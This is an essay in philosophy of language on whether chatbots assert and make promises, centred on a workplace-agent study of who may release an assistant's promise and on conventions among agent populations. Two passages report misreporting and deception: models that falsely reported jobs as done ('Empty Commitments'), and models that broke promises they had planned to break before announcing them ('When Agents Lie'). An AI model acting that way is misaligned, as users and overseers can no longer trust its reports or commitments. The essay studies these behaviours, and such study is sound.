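To show why the third condition is necessary, Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button that people press whenever it gives a wrong reading. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People are tracking its credibility, and it responds to this, but it seems absurd to say that they have sanctioned it or that its readings are assertions. Butlin and Viebahn conclude that a loss of credibility is a sanction only if it goes against the speaker's interests. They think that having interests would probably require being conscious or caring about something, and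 they see little reason to think that current chatbots are conscious or care about anything.

Participants in Lima and colleagues' study seem to have held a similar view, since they expected a machine to learn from its wrongful actions but not to be deterred by punishment.

The example shows that responding to correction isn't enough. It is less clear that the thermometer falls short because it lacks interests, since it also can't say why it gave a reading, notice that two readings conflict or defend one that somebody wrongly disputes. Williams and Bayne make this point, and add that if a thermometer could do these things, it would be harder to be sure that it asserts nothing. A person's interests may not matter much either. Someone who rings the fire brigade from a phone box, gives no name and leaves town that night will lose nothing if the report is false, but has still reported a fire.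 Butlin and Viebahn could reply that the caller is the kind of being who can lose by being caught out, even if he won't this time. That reply saves the condition, but makes it harder to see what the possible loss adds to the report.

Williams and Bayne see good reasons both for and against the view that chatbots assert things, and they don't conclude that chatbots do. In favor of the view, people find chatbots informative often enough to keep using them, and chatbots can defend, explain and withdraw what they have said. Chatbots also seem to change modes, since people call a false sentence a hallucination in an answer but not in a story they asked for. Against the view, Williams and Bayne consider four objections, and reply to each that chatbots may partly meet the requirement behind it.

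The first objection is that chatbots don't understand their words, since a system that has only processed text can't know what red looks like. But blind people partly understand "red" from what others say about it, and understanding a word like "infinity" depends much more on inference than on the senses. Many chatbots now also process images and sound.

A second objection is that asserting requires the ability to believe and intend, which chatbots lack. Williams and Bayne point to experiments on two of Meta's LLaMA models. Researchers found patterns of internal activity that corresponded to whether a statement was true, and when they altered these patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. These patterns are at least something like beliefs, because they affect what the models go on to say.

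Some theories of assertion also require *mentalising*, keeping track of what the other person knows and thinks. Williams and Bayne (2024) described language models' ability to do this as brittle. But children under three arguably lack this ability too, and they can already tell their parents many things.

The last objection is *normative* and includes Butlin and Viebahn's argument about sanctions. Williams and Bayne treat meeting two of the three conditions as a reason to put chatbots partway along the scale.

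They call what chatbots do "proto-assertion". They compare it to a toddler answering "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today. She is doing more than making noises, but she can't yet do everything that telling somebody something involves. They prefer this to Mallory's view that people only make believe that chatbots speak, because on his view a chatbot differs from a pocket calculator only in being a better prop.

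Green and Michel, two philosophers whom Williams and Bayne quote, doubt that anyone can partly assert, promise or bet. Their objection is stronger for a single claim than for a speaker's abilities. A toddler can be partly able to tell people things. But if she says the family went to the zoo when they went to a farm, her father either says "But you told me it was the zoo" or he doesn't, even if he says it more gently than he would to a teenager. "Proto-assertion" describes her stage of development well, but it doesn't settle whether she has anything to take back.

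### What a user can take away in one conversation

Suppose a choir secretary asks a chatbot to help with the notes for a concert programme, and it gets two composers' dates wrong. She can call it useless, cancel her subscription, click the thumbs-down button or close the conversation, but as far as anyone knows, none of these responses harms the chatbot in a way that matters to it. If she cancels, the company loses the money. The click may affect how the company trains a later model. If she closes the conversation, she can no longer hold the chatbot to anything in it.

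But she can change what the chatbot is entitled to say. She types, "From now on, I want a source for every date." Until then she had accepted its dates unless she saw a reason to doubt them. Now a date without a source doesn't count, and she can strike it out without showing that it is wrong. She can also lift the restriction after a page of accurate dates. This is a normative sanction, like sending a footballer off. She can impose it with one sentence, though it may lapse when she starts a new conversation.

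This can be a sanction even if the chatbot is no worse off, though Butlin and Viebahn would disagree. A footballer who is glad to leave the pitch has still been sent off. Red cards would deter nobody in a league where no player minded getting one, but they would still protect the other players by removing those who fouled them. The secretary's rule similarly protects her audience from wrong dates, whether or not the chatbot minds.

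Her rule differs from a new setting on an appliance in how the chatbot responds to it. Suppose the chatbot attaches a link to anything with four digits, including the number of seats in the hall, but still writes without a source that one composer finished his mass at thirty. It would then be responding to her much as the thermometer responds to its button. It would be doing better if it recognized that the composer's age also implies a date, looked for a source, and left the sentence out when it couldn't find one. And if she struck out a date that it had properly supported, it ought to point out that it had met her condition.

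## The workplace agent and who may release its promise

The choir secretary was the only person talking to her chatbot, so nobody else could tell it to forget about the sources. Some assistants now work in a channel that a whole team shares, where one person may ask for something and another may cancel the request. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested what AI agents do with their promises when this happens.

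In one script, Alice, an analyst, asks the team's assistant to book a meeting room, Maple, for Friday once the agenda is final. The assistant replies, "Will do. Once the agenda is final, I'll book Maple for Friday." Later Bob, an engineer, tells the assistant not to book the room.

Wei and colleagues call Alice the *creditor*, because the assistant owes the booking to her. Anyone who can release the assistant from the promise has *standing* over it. For a promise c to a creditor y, they define the set of people with standing as:

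St(c) = {y} ∪ {z : y named z to decide on c} ∪ {z : π lets z release c}

Here π is the policy of whoever operates the assistant. Alice has standing over the Maple booking. Bob would have it too if she had asked him to decide while she was away, but otherwise he is a bystander. Their manager, Carol, is also a bystander unless the policy gives her a say.

Engineers more often settle such conflicts by rank. In the benchmark *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026), an assistant that receives conflicting instructions must follow the user with more authority. Under that rule, Carol could always cancel Alice's room, but a junior colleague could not, even if Alice had put them in charge of the booking.

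### What the assistants did

Wei and colleagues wrote 1,440 scripts. They varied who tried to change the promise (the creditor, someone she had named, another colleague, her manager or a bot) and whether the speaker did so outright, by a hint or second-hand. In some scripts a colleague claimed the task was impossible. In others the creditor cancelled and a colleague then told the assistant to go ahead. Half the scripts gave the assistant a paragraph of policy saying that only the person who made a request, or someone she named, could cancel it.

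The researchers used some of these scripts, including the Maple booking, to prepare the test, and the results come from the other 1,080. Six models played the assistant. Two were OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, and the other four were open models, whose names include their size in billions of parameters. Each cell gives the percentage for runs without the policy, then for runs with it.

| Model | Dropped a promise nobody had cancelled | Carried out a promise after a valid release | Dropped a promise on a bystander's word, without asking the creditor | Obeyed a bystander's "go ahead after all" |
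| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 → 6 | 67 → 62 | 18 → 13 | 94 → 89 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8 → 6 | 53 → 43 | 19 → 5 | 100 → 94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64 → 67 | 32 → 25 | 61 → 56 | 67 → 44 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36 → 28 | 21 → 49 | 58 → 24 | 72 → 44 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31 → 25 | 4 → 8 | 64 → 21 | 72 → 11 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17 → 17 | 0 → 0 | 28 → 1 | 8 → 0 |

The smaller Qwen model and Gemma often kept promises that the creditor had cancelled. When Alice cancelled, Qwen3.5-9B would reply, "Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday." A few messages later, after a notice that the agenda was final, the model would book the room. It never disputed the cancellation, so Wei and colleagues conclude that it lost track of it.

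Qwen3.8-27B and Sol almost never did this, but they gave way to other people too easily. Without the policy, when a colleague cancelled the promise outright, Qwen3.8-27B dropped it in 89 per cent of runs and Sol in 83 per cent. When the manager did so, the figures were 97 and 100 per cent. The table's figures are lower because they also cover hints and notices from bots, and exclude runs in which the assistant asked the creditor first.

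Letting a small model reason before it acted had much the same effect as using a larger one. Without the policy, reasoning cut Gemma's rate of carrying out released promises from 53 to 9 per cent. But it also made Gemma more likely to drop promises when a bystander tried to cancel them, from 11 to 46 per cent after subtracting the promises it would have dropped anyway. The same subtraction explains Llama's odd results. Llama dropped 61 per cent of promises after a bystander tried to cancel them and 64 per cent when nobody did, so it was mostly forgetting them, not obeying bystanders.

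Under the policy, the two larger models mostly stopped obeying bystanders, because they now asked the creditor. The policy did little to stop the smaller models from carrying out promises that had been released, and it made Luna do so more often.

To find out what information would correct each error, Wei and colleagues then left out the policy and gave the assistants a running note of whom they owed the promise to. Qwen3.8-27B's rate of dropping promises for bystanders fell from 64 to 10 per cent. But Gemma carried out released promises even more often, in 74 per cent of runs, because the note still listed the booking as open after Alice had cancelled it. When the note also recorded valid releases, the figure fell to 32 per cent. An assistant needs to know both whom it owes a promise to and whether the promise still stands.

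A real assistant would not have a researcher writing such notes, so Wei and colleagues also let five of the models keep their own ledger. With its own ledger, Qwen3.5-9B carried out released promises in 6 per cent of runs instead of 67. But without the policy, the models recorded bystanders' cancellations as valid releases in 42 to 85 per cent of runs, and acted on them. Luna did best with both the ledger and the policy, handling 83 per cent of scripts correctly, compared with 49 per cent with the policy alone.

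These conversations were short, scripted and in English, and only the creditor ever answered the assistant's questions. Most scripts ran once per model, so some rates are very uncertain. One kind of task was faulty because it required the assistant to post an announcement but didn't supply the text. Sol sensibly asked for the text, never received it and never posted. These cases account for every promise Sol dropped when nobody had cancelled.

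### The score for one booking

Sol handled the Maple script correctly when it had the policy. The table shows what a scorekeeper would record before and after each message.

| What happens | Score before | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice asks for the room | The assistant owes nothing | It still owes nothing, since she has only asked |
| The assistant says it will book Maple once the agenda is final | It owes nothing | It owes Alice the booking, but not until the agenda is final |
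| Bob tells it not to book | It owes Alice the booking | It still does, but has a reason to check with her |
| The assistant asks Alice privately whether she still needs the room | It owes Alice the booking | No change |
| Alice says she does | It owes Alice the booking, though there is a doubt about whether she wants it | It owes Alice the booking, and the doubt has gone |
| A notice announces that the agenda is final | The booking isn't due yet | The booking is due |
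| The assistant checks that Maple is free, books it and tells Alice | The booking is due | It has kept its promise and owes nothing |

If Alice had said she no longer needed the room, the promise would have ended. Bob couldn't then have revived it by telling the assistant to go ahead with her request, because the promise was never made to him. He could have asked for a room himself, and if the assistant had agreed, it would have owed the booking to him.

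A possible defence of the models that obeyed the bystander is that they took his message as a new request of this kind. The timing gives this some support, because in 83 per cent of runs without the policy, Qwen3.5-9B acted on his message at once, before the condition was met. If it had been reviving its promise to Alice, it should have waited for the agenda. But the bystander asked it to go ahead with Alice's request, and an assistant that was keeping track would have noticed that she had withdrawn it.

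### Whose attitudes can change a promise

Bob's message doesn't release the assistant from its promise, because the assistant made that promise to Alice, not to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we owe what we promise only to the people we promised. Even if all six of Alice's colleagues agreed that the room was unnecessary and treated the booking as cancelled, the assistant would still owe her the booking.

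Even Alice's attitude doesn't end the promise by itself. If she has privately decided to meet in the canteen but hasn't told anyone, the promise stands until she does something to release the assistant.

The philosopher David Owens, whom Wei and colleagues cite on the power to release, thinks that promises serve an interest in authority, according to a review of his book *Shaping the Normative Landscape* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. This interest is different from an interest in getting what someone promised. On this view, an assistant that dropped the booking on Bob's word would have wronged Alice even though she didn't want the room and lost nothing, because the decision was hers.

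This is a problem for the simple view that people's attitudes create and remove commitments. But it doesn't refute the pragmatist, because promisees plausibly get the power of release from a shared practice. A company could have a practice of letting managers cancel anything an assistant has promised their staff, and Wei and colleagues' definition allows for this. They left the manager's direct cancellations and hints out of the main error rates for runs without the policy, because those cases have no single right answer. So people's general attitudes may settle who can release a promise, while their attitudes to a particular promise count only if the practice gives them a say. Users therefore need some standing to treat a chatbot as committed or as free of a commitment, and strong feelings don't give them that standing.

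### A commitment or the latest instruction?

An assistant that drops Alice's booking as soon as Bob objects may just be following the latest instruction rather than keeping track of a promise. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, a later instruction replaces an earlier one of equal authority. That is sensible when one user changes her mind, but if everyone in a channel counts as a user, the rule taken literally lets Bob cancel Alice's request. The document also gives the assistant's own earlier messages no authority, so its promise to Alice has no weight of its own against Bob's instruction. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found this part fundamentally unchanged.

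The rule may help to explain Sol's behaviour, but OpenAI didn't train Qwen3.8-27B, which behaved similarly. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) reports a larger experiment on conflicting instructions, in which Qwen models often followed the later of two messages. Qwen3.5-9B followed the later message in 81 per cent of the replies that followed either. But when both instructions were in a single message, it followed the first in 88 per cent. A person deciding what she owed to whom wouldn't care whether the instructions came in one message or two. She would also mention the conflict, which the models did in at most 3 per cent of replies.

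Qwen3.5-9B carried on in 69 per cent of runs after Alice, the creditor, cancelled outright, so "the latest instruction wins" doesn't fully describe the models in the workplace study either. The model seems to have responded to the most recent cue to act, the notice about the agenda.

Sol doesn't fit the description for a different reason. Without the policy, it usually let a colleague cancel a promise outright but hardly ever let one reinstate it. This looks more like a rule that anybody may stop an action but not everybody may start one. Some factories let any worker halt the production line, but that doesn't cancel the customer's order, and somebody still has to tell the customer about the delay. Sol often didn't tell the creditor about a cancellation. When a colleague whom the creditor had named cancelled the request, Sol told the creditor in 88 per cent of runs with the policy and in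 none without it.

Standing did affect the models' behavior, however. Wei and colleagues estimated how much each feature of a message affected the odds that an assistant would drop the promise, allowing for the other features. Across all six models, with and without the policy, the odds were about 5.8 times as high if the speaker had standing (e^1.76) but only about 1.6 times as high if she outranked the creditor (e^0.50). The best description of the larger models is therefore that they can distinguish who has standing over a promise but often disregard it when given a direct order.

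### What a perfect record would show

With the policy, Sol handled 81 per cent of scripts correctly, or 90 per cent excluding the faulty announcement task. A later model may well handle all of them. That would be good evidence that it can distinguish Alice's authority over the booking from Bob's, and therefore that it does, at least outwardly, what Brandom expects of someone who recognises another person.

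Ordinary booking software can also refuse to let anyone but Alice cancel her room, and nobody thinks it has promised her anything. An assistant does more when it works out from a casual remark that Alice has left the decision to Bob, or realises that it should ask her. A harder test would use cases in which the usual rule is doubtful. In *Promises without release*, Pruss (2015) imagines a boss promising an employee that he will be fired if he is inexcusably late again. The promise would be pointless if the employee could release his boss from it, so either it wasn't a promise or some promises don't allow release. An assistant that could see why this case is difficult would show that it understood more than a paragraph of policy.

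The experiment also can't show whether the promise itself made any difference. Wei and colleagues wrote the assistant's promise and used the same words no matter who later tried to cancel. They didn't compare this with scripts in which the assistant had said only that it would see what it could do. If the assistant protected Alice's booking equally well in those scripts, it would be keeping track of who had asked for what rather than what it had promised. Their policy paragraph would encourage this, because it is about requests and doesn't mention promises.

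The assistants also had nothing to gain by breaking their word. Shi and colleagues had found models breaking public promises in single-round games. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models in ten-round games, where a player who broke a promise could lose the others' trust. The same model could keep every promise in one game and break almost all of them in another. When models broke a promise, they had usually planned to before they announced it. A perfect record in booking rooms would therefore be weak evidence that a model keeps its promises when they are inconvenient.

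A careful promisor also considers whether she can do what she is about to promise. The assistants in the workplace study always had the tools they needed, but those tested in *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) often didn't. They would say "I'll remind you tomorrow" although they couldn't run again until the user wrote to them. Without tools or information about this limit, four small open models made such promises or falsely reported the job as done in 46 per cent of replies, and Sol did so in 4 per cent. Telling the small models about the limit cut their failures nearly in half. An empty promise doesn't necessarily mean that nobody is bound, since people also promise what they can't deliver and then owe an apology. But a speaker that never checks whether it can keep its promises gives others little reason to rely on them.

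Even an assistant that passed all these tests might not be the one that owes Alice the room. Wei and colleagues define a commitment so that the assistant is the debtor, which they must do to score its replies. One could instead say that the company owes Alice the room and the assistant is the clerk who keeps its diary. The clerk should still ignore Bob, ask Alice and book Maple when the agenda is final, so the study's correct answers would stay the same.

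## Populations of model agents without human scorekeepers

When Alice's assistant promised her a meeting room, it used English words that people had made meaningful, and she could hold it to the promise by complaining if it forgot. In the 2018 interview with Frápolli and Wischin, Brandom distinguished joining a human practice like this from a group of computers creating its own without us, which he expected to be much harder. The computers would have to treat one another in ways that gave their messages meaning even if no person ever read them. He added that the group could be several programs running on one machine.

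Brandom saw no reason in principle why computers couldn't join our practice or form their own, since keeping track of commitments and entitlements doesn't require being alive. But computers on their own would have to set the standards for using their words as well as make claims with them. A chatbot that joins our practice, even as a second-class member, uses words that already have standards, so a chemist can correct it if it misuses "copper".

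### Knowing what to ignore

Brandom thought the biggest technical barrier to either achievement was reasoning in which a new fact can undo a good inference, as the awnings undid the one about the wet streets. He had explained why this is so hard in a 2007 lecture, *Artificial Intelligence and Analytic Pragmatism*. The philosopher Jerry Fodor invented the word "fridgeon" for any particle, anywhere, at a time when Fodor's fridge is on. When the fridge starts up, every floor in the world becomes made of fridgeons, but nobody crossing a room wonders whether the floor will still hold her. Anyone who has a language can describe endless facts like this and has to ignore nearly all of them. She can't do so by learning a list of irrelevant facts, because whether the fridge is on matters if the question is whether Fodor's milk is still fresh.

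Brandom argued that programmers probably couldn't build this skill out of simpler skills that a creature without language might have. Such a creature can't ignore fridgeons, because it could never notice them. He didn't claim the argument was conclusive, and he allowed that a learner could also gain the skill through training, as children do when they learn to talk. He thought only experience could show what a particular kind of training will do for a particular kind of learner. Language models also get their abilities from training, so his argument doesn't count against them, and one has to test what they can do.

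The results are mixed but improving quickly. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested nine models on rules about made-up things, so that the models couldn't rely on what they had read. For example, a problem might state that kitylus normally glow and that Atool is a kitylu, and later add that Atool is an exception. When a new fact defeated a conclusion that GPT-5.1 had accepted, the model gave the conclusion up only 3.5 per cent of the time. GPT-5-mini recognised 95 per cent of the time that the new fact weakened its conclusion, but changed its answer only 20 per cent of the time.

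These figures come from problems about general rules and their exceptions. GPT-5.1 did much better on problems about which properties a subcategory inherits, where it also ignored more than 99 per cent of irrelevant facts. When Qwen3-32B answered without reasoning at length first, it was 67 percentage points more accurate when new evidence supported its conclusion than when the evidence defeated it, but letting it reason first cut the gap to about one point.

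*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) set harder problems, in which arguments attack and defend one another, and counted an answer as a success only if it met every requirement. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 34.5 per cent of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 62.9 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash 82.4 per cent. Even Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse when the arguments were more entangled, solving 88.1 per cent of the simplest third of the problems and 76.5 per cent of the most complex third.

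So the barrier Brandom described is no longer a good reason to expect computers to fail. It hasn't disappeared, though. The writer of a test problem has already put everything that could matter on the page, so fridgeons never come up. An agent repairing a large program has to work out more of what to ignore for itself, because nobody tells it which of a thousand files are relevant.

### Twenty-four agents and ten letters

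Being able to reason isn't enough to give a group its own standards. In the best-known experiment on whether groups of language models can develop shared conventions, *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 agents, all copies of the same model, play a simple game. On each turn, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from the same list of ten. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent could see what had happened in its last five encounters. The instructions didn't mention a group, so no agent was trying to bring about general agreement.

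The groups settled on a single letter anyway, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models. Groups of 200 agents and groups choosing from 26 letters also reached agreement.

The winning letter depended partly on a preference that agents developed as they played. When the only choices were Q and M, most groups ended up with M, although agents with no experience of the game showed no clear preference. An agent based on Llama 3.1 nearly always kept a letter that had just matched (99.4 per cent of the time) and nearly always dropped one that hadn't (97.3 per cent). After two encounters it had begun to lean towards M, depending on what it had seen. Testing one agent without a history would not have revealed this preference.

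The researchers then added agents that always chose the other letter to groups that had already agreed on one. Once there were enough of these agents, the rest of the group switched. In experiments with people, about 25 per cent of the group has been enough. For the models, the share needed depended on the model and on which letter the group had started with, and ranged from 2 per cent with Llama 3 to 67 per cent with Llama 2. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that began with the less popular letter abandoned it even when no such agents were added.

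There is little sign that these agents took anything to be correct, so the winning letter may not be like the Kwakiutl greeting, which is correct as soon as everyone takes it to be. Their instructions were to predict a player's next choice from the record, as an observer would. When two agents chose different letters, neither could object, and each usually switched. If the same two had met again straight away with only two letters to choose from, they would probably have failed to match again, because both would have switched. The lost points weren't a sanction by the other agent either, since under the rules of the game both agents lost 50 points, including the one that had used the usual letter.

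The newcomers also won purely by repeating themselves, and nobody could ask them why they preferred Q. People who thought M was correct might have gone on using it and avoided anyone who didn't, but these agents couldn't choose their partners or say anything except a letter. The experiment therefore shows that language models can agree without holding each other to a standard, not that they are unable to hold each other to one. Even if the agents had corrected each other, their letters wouldn't have been claims that something is the case, just as the builder's "Slab!" wasn't.

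### Giving too little

Agents in another experiment could at least disapprove of each other. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) had twelve agents play in groups of four for twenty rounds. Each agent received ten tokens and decided how many to put into a common fund. The researchers multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it equally, so an agent lost 0.6 of a token for each one it contributed, while the other three gained 0.4 each. After every round the agents rated one another and privately reported what contribution they thought was typical and what they thought was acceptable.

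Agents that gave less than their groupmates got worse ratings, and those with poor ratings found it harder to get into good groups later. Agents also tended to give more after a round in which they had given less than they called acceptable. This comes closer to treating a departure as a mistake, even one's own. By the end, the agents in a group largely agreed about what was typical, and somewhat less about what was acceptable.

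However, Muralidharan and colleagues instructed the agents to approve or disapprove of each other, and their program turned the ratings into exclusion, which happened to fewer than 1 per cent of agents. Asking agents what was acceptable also made them contribute more, so the question partly created the attitude it was supposed to measure. Some groups could talk before they decided, and by the last rounds 98 per cent of messages expressed agreement. The researchers classified each message by what it proposed and whether it expressed agreement, so it is unclear whether any agent asked a groupmate that contributed little to explain itself. They used four small models, and stronger ones might behave differently.

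An agent can also fit into a group without knowing which of the group's habits matter. In *Reading the Room* (2026), agents try to join a debating group whose members share their reasoning only with those who follow a hidden norm. The language models also copied the group's unnecessary habits, and kept copying them when this put them at a disadvantage.

### Complaints on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents are supposed to post, opened in January 2026. A person sets up each agent, which then visits the site at regular intervals and works through a checklist it downloads there. On 9 February, agents published 356,389 posts containing code for creating units of a digital token, 96 per cent of that day's posts.

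Other agents objected. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found 886 posts that discussed the token in communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, and 305 of them were complaints. One protested that "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam". Of the 51 communities where agents complained, 30 contained none of the token posts. Their members may have seen the spam elsewhere on the site, but they seem to have thought it was wrong, not just inconvenient in their own communities.

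No researcher had asked these agents to rate anyone, so their complaints are the best evidence in these studies that agents treat some conduct as a mistake. But Feng and colleagues counted complaints made in separate posts, not in replies to the agents responsible. An agent that complains in a separate post criticises those agents but doesn't ask them for a reason.

An agent that did ask would rarely have got an answer. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) draws on 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first weeks. In 91 per cent of the discussions, the original poster never came back to comment. The researchers used a program trained on human debates to compare messages with their replies. It detected no argumentative connection in 65 per cent of cases, and disagreement in only 0.01 per cent. The program may well have missed polite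 objections, but the agents also hardly ever used the site's simplest sanction, voting down only about one comment in 6,000.

The checklist explains some of this. Agents ignored general advice to vote for good posts until the checklist included voting as a step. People follow instructions too, but someone who cares whether claims are justified usually doesn't need a reminder every half hour to object to unjustified ones.

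Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, found that posts telling other agents to do something drew a higher proportion of cautious replies than other posts did, though most replies were neutral. They identified the cautious replies by looking for words such as "unsafe" and "risky". Such a warning takes away a speaker's entitlement only if others then stop relying on what the speaker says, and the text of the replies doesn't show whether any agent did.

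### Whose words are they?

Even if the agents on Moltbook had argued all day, they would have done it mostly in words they learned from human writing, where they also learned what spam is and that people complain about it. One might object that the agents' complaints therefore have only borrowed meaning, and that Moltbook merely imitates a human forum.

The naming game mostly avoids this objection, because no human practice had made M the right answer, but it does so only by giving the agents nothing to discuss. The agents on Moltbook had a language rich enough to argue in, but it came from humans.

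People who borrow a word can eventually gain authority over how they use it. Americans took the word "football" from the British and use it for a different game. A British visitor who tells them they are playing it wrong is mistaken, because American players and officials now decide the rules. Every child also takes her first words from other people. So where the agents got their words matters less than the objection assumes, and less than who can now correct the way they use them.

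The objection succeeds against a strict reading of Brandom's question. He asked whether computers could create meaning independently of any interaction with us, and training on human writing is an interaction with us. To show that computers could have invented language, researchers would need agents that had never learned a human language. Experiments with existing models could show the weaker claim that a community of agents can give new words a meaning and maintain it without people. That would still be a case of the original intentionality that Brandom thinks only communities have.

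Suppose the agents running a warehouse start to use an invented word, "dorn", for crates that nothing may stand on. A new agent labels a crate dorn and then puts another crate on top. If the others are only trying to predict the new agent, they will expect it to stack things on crates it labels dorn. If they hold it to the label, they will tell it to either move the upper crate or withdraw the label. It might answer that the upper crate is empty and weighs almost nothing. They would then have to decide whether this justifies an exception, which takes the kind of reasoning that Brandom thought computers would find hardest. If the new agent had no good answer, they might check its labels before relying on them until it had got enough of them right.

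Agents might also criticise colleagues who let such mistakes pass. If nobody had told them to, this would be some evidence that they cared about the standard and not only about their own crates. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) mentions an experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues in which agents developed rules for punishing those who failed to punish others.

Researchers could therefore remove any instruction to rate or correct, and see whether the agents still did so. They could also repeat the experiment with the stubborn minority, but let the agents argue. One agent might give a good reason for changing how they use "dorn", while a larger number repeated a different use. In the naming game, repetition alone was enough to win. If the warehouse agents followed the good reason instead, they would be treating common usage as something that could be mistaken. It would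 be even stronger evidence if a person came to work there, called a crate dorn because it was red, and had to accept correction from the agents.
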